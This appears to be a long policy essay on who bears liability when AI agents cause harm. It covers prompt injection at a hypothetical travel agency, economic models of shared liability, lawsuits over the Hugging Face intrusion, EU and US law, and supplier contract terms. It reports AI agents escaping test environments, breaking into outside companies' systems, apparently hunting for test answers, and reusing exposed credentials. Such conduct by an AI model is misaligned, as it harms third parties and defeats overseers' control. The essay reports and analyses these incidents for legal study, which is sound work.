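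The statement is about AI as the attacker's tool. Many of the organisations attacked may not run an AI agent, so it is weak evidence about prompt injection, where the deployer's own agent does the damage. It also concerns what organisations can prevent, not who could prevent it most cheaply. Thousands of organisations fixing the same flaw may together spend far more than one supplier would have spent avoiding it. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the technology trade association techUK's summary of the NCSC's annual review, reports that patching flaws by hand cannot keep pace with machines that find them, and that the long-term answer is technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. Small firms also struggle to afford the basics, and the British government has set up a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a basic security certificate for them.

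The NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed. Martin reports that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but that the agency warns this may change if later tools are designed for stealth. A week after the statement, the AI Security Institute published tests in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted entry point. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as cautioning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The models ran with their safeguards off. Still, Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days.

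So the statement holds for the attacks of autumn 2026 but may not hold for long. It shows that many organisations leave cheap precautions undone. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A firm that has kept a default password for ten years probably knows how to change it. It either doesn't expect to pay for the harm or has nobody to do the work. Liability helps with the first problem, but a short list of required controls would probably do more for the second.

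### When several parties must take care

The cheapest precaution is often not the only one worth taking. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on training that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 2.5% at each of 10,000 deployers like the travel agency. The training would cost $500 per deployer and save each deployer and the people in its files $20,000 a year. The agency's address rule costs $30,000 and removes two thirds of whatever risk is left, which saves $80,000 a year without the training and about $67,000 with it. The developer's spending prevents far more loss per dollar, but the agency should adopt the rule as well. The rule would stop paying for itself only if the developer brought the risk below about 1.1%.

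If the law makes the developer pay for the whole $4 million leak, including the $1 million that the agency would otherwise lose, the agency has no reason to spend $30,000 on the rule. The leak then stays nearly three times as likely as it would be with the rule. If the agency pays for the whole leak instead, the developer gains from better training only to the extent that customers notice it and pay more.

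Courts typically reduce or refuse compensation to a party that was itself careless. The economist Hal Varian concluded in 2004 that the party best able to manage a security risk should bear all the liability. In *Information Security and Externalities* (2007), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued for dividing it among the software's seller, the attack tool's writer, the attacker and the network's owner, with neither the seller nor the owner bearing all of it. At the time, he wrote, the owner bore the whole cost, so sellers had no financial reason to make software secure.

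One reader of the essay quoted a news report in which the programmer Alan Cox told a House of Lords committee that software can interact with other companies' products in too many ways for its vendor to answer for them all. A rational vendor held liable for those interactions would forbid customers to install anything else. AI agents raise the same problem, because a developer that had to pay for every leak from every agent could refuse to let its model read email.

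### Losses, patching costs and standards

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) examines this kind of reaction in a model of a software vendor and its users. When the vendor issues a patch, each user has to test and install it at some cost, and many don't. Unpatched users make the network more dangerous for everyone else. Patching cannot help against a zero-day attack, in which attackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has issued a patch.

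The paper compares three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks. Under patch liability, the vendor pays some or all of users' patching costs when it finds the flaw in time. The third policy requires the vendor to meet a standard while developing the software. In the long run, when the vendor can make its product more secure, the results depend mainly on how common zero-day attacks are.

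| Policy | Zero-day attacks rare | Zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise security spending and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be the best share | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Security standard | Can do better than either kind of liability | Does worse than sharing patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

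In the short run, the vendor cannot change the product, and loss liability does not improve welfare. Patch liability can improve it if patching is expensive and zero-day attacks are unlikely, or if patching is cheap and zero-day attacks are likely.

Loss liability does badly because a vendor can reduce what it owes by having fewer people use its software. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short account of the same research, August explains that a vendor tends to do this by raising its price. Even where the vendor spends more on security, welfare mostly falls. Patch liability instead influences users. August suggests that vendors could offer a discount to customers who agree to patch, since a vendor can check whether they have.

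For ordinary software flaws, AI deployers currently seem closer to the left-hand column. techUK reports that even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had patches, and the NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. August and Tunca's results favour a standard for suppliers in these conditions. If AI lets attackers find new flaws faster than suppliers can fix them, the right-hand column will apply, and sharing the cost of patching will look better.

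Prompt injection fits the model less well because a deployer cannot install a patch that permanently fixes the weakness. The nearest equivalent is narrowing permissions after a warning. A platform could still use August's discount and charge the travel agency less if the agency switched on the address rule, which the platform can verify from its own settings. The model also leaves out third parties such as the emergency contact. All of its victims use the software and can decide whether to patch, and a higher price at least protects some of them by deterring them from buying it.

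### Partial liability with a standard

*Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a vendor that can spend money on deterring attacks, for example with better authentication, or on looking for flaws in the finished product and warning customers before attackers find the flaws. Expert customers can act on a warning, at some cost to themselves, while other customers never do. Lam finds that a vendor liable for all the damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on finding flaws.

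In a simplified example, an attack has a 10% chance of happening and would cost an expert customer $1,000, or $200 if she has acted on a warning. Acting costs her $30. The warning reduces expected damage by $80, so society gains $50 after subtracting her $30. A vendor fined for all the damage counts the full $80 as its gain, because the customer pays the $30. It therefore invests too much in finding flaws and issuing warnings. Because it expects to catch more flaws later, it also has less reason to deter attacks in the first place.

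If the vendor is liable for only 62.5% of the damage, it counts $50 for each warning, which is the right amount. But it has too little reason to deter attacks, because it pays for only part of the damage they do. A minimum standard for deterrence makes up the difference. Full liability with a standard cannot bring about the best outcome, but Lam proves that partial liability with a standard can, whether the vendor pays a fine or compensates customers.

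The usual argument for partial liability is that customers grow careless when somebody else pays for their losses. Lam's result doesn't depend on this, because everyone in the model can see how much care everyone else takes. It depends on the cost of customers' precautions, and deployers of AI agents have many costly precautions to take. A developer that had to pay for every leak might send its customers a stream of warnings and leave them to rebuild their agents each time. The model omits attackers who choose their targets. It also omits prices, and therefore the vendor's option of driving customers away, which was very important in August and Tunca's analysis. Lam's model supports dividing the loss, but each party's share would depend on costs that nobody has measured for AI agents.

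### When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is

A court can compare everyone's costs after a breach, but the parties have to choose their precautions beforehand, often without knowing what the others would have to spend. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that in this situation the least-cost avoider rule can fail to produce the precautions it was meant to encourage.

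Suppose a filter would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, and either the platform or the deployer could install it. It would cost the platform $60,000. The platform thinks the deployer's cost is equally likely to be $40,000 or $80,000, and it knows that a court will later hold whichever of them had the lower cost liable for the whole loss. The platform therefore expects to pay $50,000 if nobody installs the filter, which is less than the filter would cost, so it doesn't install it. The deployer's cost is in fact $80,000, and it is no more certain that it will be held liable, so it doesn't install the filter either. The $100,000 of expected harm goes unprevented, even though the platform could have prevented it for $60,000.

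Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so each gains by waiting for the other to act. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the tragedy of common safety. Fines avoid this problem because a firm that breaks the rule pays whether or not an accident follows, and whatever the other firm does. In the example, a regulator that ordered the platform to install the filter would save $40,000. If the regulator mistakenly ordered the deployer to install it instead, it would still save $20,000.

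Like Kolstad and colleagues' argument, this one does not depend on victims who fail to sue or firms that cannot pay. It does require that either party's precaution be enough alone, which is true of some filters but not of model training and permissions, since both are needed. It also requires a regulator free of industry influence, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge they assume. They find that liability can work if a party that takes care can recover what it spent. August and Tunca's patch liability is similar, since it too shares the cost of the precaution instead of the loss.

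A certificate is another way to settle in advance who must do what. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user who lets an agent operate her account on someone else's website. The company that provides the agent spends too little on safety because some of the harm falls on the website and on other people. But if the website can refuse every agent, nobody invests much in building good ones. Zhang and Xu propose that websites must admit agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as clear user authorisation and auditable records, but may refuse the rest. Their simulations favour this arrangement, though the figures are illustrative.

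### Developers or deployers

The case for making developers primarily answerable grows stronger as agents become more autonomous. A clerk who asks an assistant to draft one reply knows roughly what it will do, but asking it to clear the refund queue lets the model decide which files to open and whom to contact, and the developer shaped those decisions in training. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Even a travel agency that knows its own files thoroughly could not have predicted that, whereas the developer can test for it once on behalf of everyone.

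The same incidents also support the case for holding deployers liable. Someone gave those models internet access, and someone else left the credentials unsecured. The deployer chooses the model's files and tools and, in part, how autonomously it acts. Developer liability also reaches fewer cases when the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, since the developer may not know that the deployment exists.

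Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from and how often the system is in use. For agents, one natural division would make the developer liable for a model that obeys planted instructions too readily or breaks into systems unasked, and the deployer liable for granting access that the task did not require. The deployer's share is harder to determine when an agent is more autonomous, because limiting its access costs more. The address rule cost the travel agency $30,000 a year when the assistant only answered questions about bookings. If the agent also had to negotiate with hotels and chase airlines for refunds, exceptions to the rule might push the cost to $100,000, more than the $80,000 that the rule saves. The agency would then no longer be at fault for omitting the rule, and better training might be the cheapest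 precaution left. A court would still have to ask whether the agency needed one agent for all these tasks, or could have kept the customer files with a second agent that never wrote to strangers.

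## What a harmed party must prove, and against whom

A court compares precautions only after somebody has sued. American negligence law generally requires the claimant to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury and was closely enough connected to it, and that she suffered damage (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If an AI agent caused the harm, she must also find out whose agent it was.

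### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on those models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to such tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents took part.

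OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, because it trained the models and set their task. Hugging Face was a third party. Responsibility is harder to assign in some of the other intrusions that came to light in 2026. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three companies' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during a security test. Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. The victim of that intrusion could sue Meta or Irregular, and each would have reason to blame the other.

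### Finding the responsible system

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI reported that its agents had carried it out. Victims can't count on a developer to disclose its role. In May, an attack forced RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, to stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating.

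California alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control while privately admitting to more than 80. Many of these may have harmed nobody outside the company, and OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations. But an organisation that nobody notifies must rely on its own logs, and it may be unable to tell from them who trained the model that broke in.

Agents leave unusually full records. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions. But the defendant usually holds the most useful evidence: what instructions the agents had, what the monitoring detected, and who saw the warnings. A private claimant can normally demand this material only once a suit is under way. Even California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas before suing, complains of having received little more than public information and redacted messages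 (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

### Whose act it was

Dickinson Wright thinks a company that argues its AI agent acted on its own has a poor defence, even under older law. The leading American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

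Air Canada made a version of the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about bereavement fares, when it claimed that its chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. The decision does not bind American courts, though Dickinson Wright expects them to reach the same result. It helps claims against deployers like the travel agency, but the customer in that case had relied on bad advice. The emergency contact in the agency's files had not relied on any advice, so she would still have to show that the agency was careless.

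California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Because the rule covers anyone who "used" the AI, it applies to deployers as well as developers.

The statute removes only that defence. A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility. In a Californian court, the travel agency could blame the software company's input checks, but not its own assistant.

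### Reasonable care

Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that the company was careless, but Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers. The claimant would therefore probably have to show carelessness in how the company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo also told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

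A harmed party would have plenty to support a claim against OpenAI. California alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it ignored signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI has said that the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Reducing safeguards doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because nobody can measure how well a model attacks computers while its safeguards make it refuse to try. A court would probably look more closely at how the test was contained and how quickly anyone noticed that the agents had escaped.

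OpenAI could argue that nobody had foreseen an attack like the one in July, which it called unprecedented. California replies that the company had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. Whatever its merits for July, the defence weakens with each new incident, and it would be hard to make for the one California alleges took place on 20 September. California says another agent escaped that day, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and got into an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

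Published advice makes it easier for a claimant to prove fault by an ordinary deployer. A firm that had taken none of the measures in the NCSC's interim guidance could not easily argue that nobody knew what to do. The claimant also does not always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may reasonably infer fault without seeing the underlying data. A court could draw a similar inference if an assistant emailed twenty thousand records to a stranger. It is less clear which party the court should find at fault, because the leak would look much the same whether the developer, the platform or the agency had been careless.

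### Causation

A careless defendant is liable only if its carelessness caused the harm, and the claimant normally has to prove that it more likely than not did. This rule can produce odd results with security precautions, because most of them only make a breach less likely.

In the travel agency's case, the address rule would have prevented two out of every three leaks, so the emergency contact can show that it would probably have prevented hers. If she instead sues the developer for leaving out the extra training, she loses on these figures. The training would have cut the yearly chance of a leak only from 3% to 2.5%, preventing one leak in six, so she can't show that it would probably have prevented hers. Everyone else in her position at all 10,000 deployers would lose for the same reason. Negligence law can therefore fail to reward the developer for the kind of precaution that costs least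 per dollar of harm prevented.

Better evidence might help her prove her claim. If someone has kept the original message and the same version of the model, an expert can send the message a thousand times to that model and a thousand times to one with the extra training, and count the leaks. If the model with the extra training resists the message nearly every time, that is good evidence that the training would have prevented her leak. But by the time she sues, the developer may have retired the model and the agency may have deleted the message.

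The agency could also argue that the attacker caused the leak. American courts usually reject this argument when the defendant failed to take a precaution against that very kind of crime. No outside attacker was involved at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because the agents had used two flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In most states that would reduce any compensation, but in the few that keep contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Hugging Face might also have faced lawsuits, since The Indian Express includes the breached company among those that people could sue.

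### Recoverable loss

Some claims fail because of the type of harm, even when the fault is obvious. US courts are often unwilling to award negligence damages for purely financial loss if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Much of the loss from a security breach is of this kind, including investigators' bills, lost bookings and time spent on the phone to the bank. People whose details have leaked but who have not yet been defrauded may have trouble getting a court to hear their claims.

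Loss is less of an obstacle under computer-crime law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who has suffered at least $5,000 of loss sue, and the cost of responding to an intrusion counts towards that amount. The Act otherwise seems to suit a company in Hugging Face's position, but it prohibits *intentional* access without authorisation, and OpenAI set its agents a test without asking them to break into anyone's systems. Several law firms whose notes The Indian Express summarises say that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program, rather than a person, causes the intrusion.

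The closest ruling came on 5 August 2026, when a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered private Amazon customer accounts. Because those agents were acting for human users, the decision offers little guidance on agents that break into systems nobody sent them to.

California's computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes it, so a claimant must prove what the company knew. AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but removing that defence doesn't prove the company knew what it was doing. Repeated escapes may help the claimant more, because a company that keeps running the same kind of test after dozens of them will find it harder to deny knowledge, though being aware of a risk still falls short of intending the result.

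### Who has sued

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to, although he told CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy the company. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided that someone else should sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

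| Who sued OpenAI | Date | Legal basis | What they want | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | 1 June 2026 | Negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, over ChatGPT | Damages, penalties, limits on new models | Request for a temporary injunction pending in early November |
| LASST | 29 September 2026 | California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI is contesting it as "completely without merit" |
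| California's attorney general | 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, surrender of profits, penalties | No ruling by mid-November |

Florida sued before the Hugging Face intrusion, and its original complaint concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state raised the issue of the agents only in September, when it asked for the injunction. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but over the design and marketing of ChatGPT.

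LASST does not believe that any agent has hacked it. It alleges that it was harmed because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI may well dispute whether such a harm entitles LASST to sue.

California avoids several of the difficulties described above. It can sue without being a victim itself, and it can argue that OpenAI's practices are unfair or a public nuisance without proving an individual's loss. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named as defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, they would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for OpenAI. If a court counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. The court-ordered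 changes California seeks would probably matter more than either sum. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

In Shavell's terms, this was close to an ideal case for liability. The harm was traceable, the injurer could pay, and the victim was a company with expert investigators. The victim still chose not to claim, so the injurer had almost no chance of having to pay it damages. One case can't show how often injurers pay, and Hugging Face's customers seem to have lost little. But technology companies often have commercial reasons not to sue one another, and a deployer will take that into account when deciding how much to spend on security.

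### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

European law lets some victims claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

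The claim is also easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The Directive is much narrower about who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can recover compensation, so a business cannot use it for its own losses. Compensation covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss or invasion of privacy is not enough by itself to support a claim.

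| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| Wipes the travel agency's booking records | No, because the victim is a business and the data are professional |
| Emails the emergency contact's details to a criminal | Not for the leak itself, because nobody destroyed or corrupted her data |
| Breaks into a company such as Hugging Face | No, for the company's own losses |

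Most of the harm in the travel agency's case therefore falls outside the Directive. The emergency contact would do better under EU data-protection law, which lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage from unlawful handling of their data.

For the harms the Directive covers, manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect is the lack of a software update needed to keep the product safe and the update was within their control. A developer that hosts its own model will nearly always have that control. It also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the weakness, although a victim who failed to install an available update may receive less compensation.

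These rules normally do not apply to a deployer, because it is not the manufacturer. It becomes one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless a more specific product-safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A travel agency that connected a booking assistant to a mailbox, as the supplier intended, would not meet this test, but it might if it retrained the assistant to pay hotels and moved it to its own servers. Even then, the agency could avoid liability for defects in parts that its changes had not affected.

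When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them. OpenAI would probably not have been liable under the Directive for its internal research model, because a manufacturer has a defence if it has neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

### Two American bills

Two proposals before Congress would divide responsibility between developers and deployers in quite different ways. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), sponsored by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability law for AI, similar to the European approach. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion, would extend computer-crime law, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

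| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Announced on 1 October 2026; not law |
| Harm covered | Physical, property, financial, reputational and serious emotional harm | Damage or loss from hacking |
| Developer liable if | It was careless in design or warnings, broke an express warranty, or supplied an unreasonably dangerous defective product | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
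| Deployer liable if | It substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or the developer cannot be made to answer | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage |
| Criminal liability | No | Yes |

Reports differ on the second bill's status. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as already introduced, while Dickinson Wright wrote in November only that the senators had announced it. The bill's test for deployers needs some interpretation, because a program has no state of mind and so cannot be reckless. Hawley explained in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

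Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers would face little liability for using a system as its developer intended. Such use is neither modification nor misuse, and a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. The deployer would take the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The travel agency would therefore have a good reason to avoid an assistant built on a model from an untraceable foreign supplier, but no reason to adopt the address rule. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

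It also has some surprising gaps. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a hacked company may have no claim of its own. The strict-liability clause and the main test for a defective design both assess the product at the time of "sale or distribution", which is hard to apply to an internal research model that nobody has sold.

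The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better. Liability would depend on whether OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do, rather than on whether it intended the break-in, which is difficult to prove. A company that is measuring its agents' hacking ability plainly has reason to know. The bill seems less suited to prompt injection, because an assistant tricked by hidden text into sending out the agency's own files has arguably not hacked anybody. Neither bill, then, would do much to hold the agency liable for giving its assistant too much access. That would remain a matter for state negligence law, which the AI LEAD Act would displace only where the two conflict.

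### How jurors divide the fault

In an American negligence case, the jury often has to assign each party a percentage of the fault. It cannot assign any to the AI itself, but jurors may blame the AI anyway. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant read two of four stories. The four were about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files.

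Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it, and the AI itself. The study calls the company the deployer and does not distinguish it from the developer. The researchers then told participants the AI could not bear any fault and had them divide it again. In a third round, participants learned some of the legal rules and could see what their percentages meant in money.

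About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 usable judgments. In 71 of those 97, the company did not take over all of the AI's share in the second round. Part of that share went to the victim in 23 judgments, to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

Some of this is arithmetic, because when one party drops out, everyone else's share has to grow a little. After allowing for that, the researchers still found that blame had shifted from the company to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This is a better measure of bias than the 73% figure, which depends on a legal position rather than a neutral baseline, because it assumes that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault.

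Three participants' answers show how much difference this can make. All three first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim of the leaked manuscript, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a loss of $100,000.

| Second division (victim / company / user) | Company pays only its own share | Company can be made to pay the user's share too |
|---|---|---|
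| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim gets only the amount in the middle column. The last column shows the effect of joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when users can't pay, but not when jurors move the AI's share onto the victim.

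Such a rule might lead jurors to invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third round provides some reassurance. Among participants who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But the participants worked alone from a short written story, while real jurors listen to lawyers and argue with one another.

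The travel agency offers the assistant to its customers, but to the software company it is just another user. If a jury found both companies careless, joint and several liability would let the emergency contact collect all her damages from the agency, whose name is the only one she knows. The agency would then have to seek the software company's share, and its success might depend on the terms it accepted when it signed up.

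## How contracts and insurance move the loss

The contract terms would probably leave the agency with most of the loss. A court decides which company must compensate the emergency contact, but the companies may already have agreed that one will reimburse another, or that a supplier owes its customer no more than a small sum. *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (Barnes Law, 2026) points out that a business's contract with its AI supplier may become critical once the business has to answer for what its AI told a customer, as Air Canada did. These contracts do not bind the emergency contact, but they help determine which company has a financial reason to prevent the next leak.

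The main device is an indemnity, a promise to pay somebody else's damages and legal costs. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the whole $3 million that the leak cost other people. If the software company has indemnified the developer, and the agency has indemnified the software company, the developer can claim the money from the software company, which can claim it from the agency. The agency has only $600,000 of assets, so the software company has to pay the other $2.4 million. If the software company can't pay either, the developer bears the loss.

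### What the suppliers' terms provide

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standard terms for business customers. The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood on 23 November 2026.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses them | The customer judges whether they suit its purpose and where a person should review them |
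| Warranty | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" |
| Cap on damages | The customer's last twelve months of fees | The same |
| Supplier indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies supplier for | Claims over its applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies |

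OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a separate clause for agents and override the main agreement where the two conflict. The clause covers OpenAI's personal agents, called "dots", and similar features: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The customer must also supervise an agent in proportion to what could go wrong, and is responsible for anything the agent buys. Anthropic achieves much the same result by making customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

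This is reasonable when the harm comes from access the customer chose to give. But the same wording covers an agent that uses a stranger's exposed password to break into a system nobody mentioned, and the developer is better placed than the customer to foresee such a break-in.

Under the "as is" clause, the supplier does not promise that the service will be accurate or fit for a particular job. A customer could complain if a safeguard described in OpenAI's documentation was missing, but would struggle to complain that the model had obeyed a planted instruction unless the documentation had promised that it wouldn't. OpenAI also disclaims security failures caused by the customer's own content. A planted email reaches the model as part of that content, so OpenAI could argue that the disclaimer covers prompt injection.

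English law gives the customer a slightly better default. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, a 1982 statute implies a promise that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill, although contracts often replace this with a duty to follow good industry practice. For agents, good practice might mean starting them on narrow tasks with tight restrictions, logging incidents and telling customers about known limitations. Both promises concern how carefully the supplier built and ran the agent, and suppliers rarely guarantee how it will behave.

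The cap has the largest effect on who pays. Suppose the travel agency pays $24,000 a year for its assistant, on terms like these. If the victims recover everything, the leak costs the agency $4 million, and it can get back at most $24,000 from the supplier, or 0.6%. Both suppliers also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, though OpenAI makes an exception, still subject to the cap, if it has broken its own security commitments. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap applies to both negligence and strict liability, with an exception only for indemnities.

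Contracts give customers less protection for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower, and OpenAI accepts no liability for its own.

A cap also weakens the supplier's reason to take care. The extra training in the earlier example cost $500 per deployer and cut the yearly chance of a leak by half a percentage point. With a $24,000 cap, a developer that sold directly to the agency would save only $120 a year in expected damages from the training. The cap would have to exceed $100,000, more than four years' fees, before contract liability alone made the training worthwhile.

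### Indemnities in both directions

The suppliers' own indemnities cover claims that a model's output copied someone's work, which have little to do with security. The supplier will defend the customer and pay any damages, but the exceptions are wide. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer switched off or ignored its safety features, or combined the output with another company's products. Anthropic has a similar exception for combinations. Agents are useful mostly because they work with other companies' products, so their deployers may have less protection than the indemnities seem to offer. Neither supplier promises to indemnify the customer for leaked personal data or a break-in.

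The customer's promises to the supplier cover more, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps them. If the emergency contact sued OpenAI over an assistant the software company had built on OpenAI's model, the software company would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. The clause has no exception for OpenAI's own carelessness, though courts often read such a clause narrowly when it would protect a company from its own negligence. Anthropic's version excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement.

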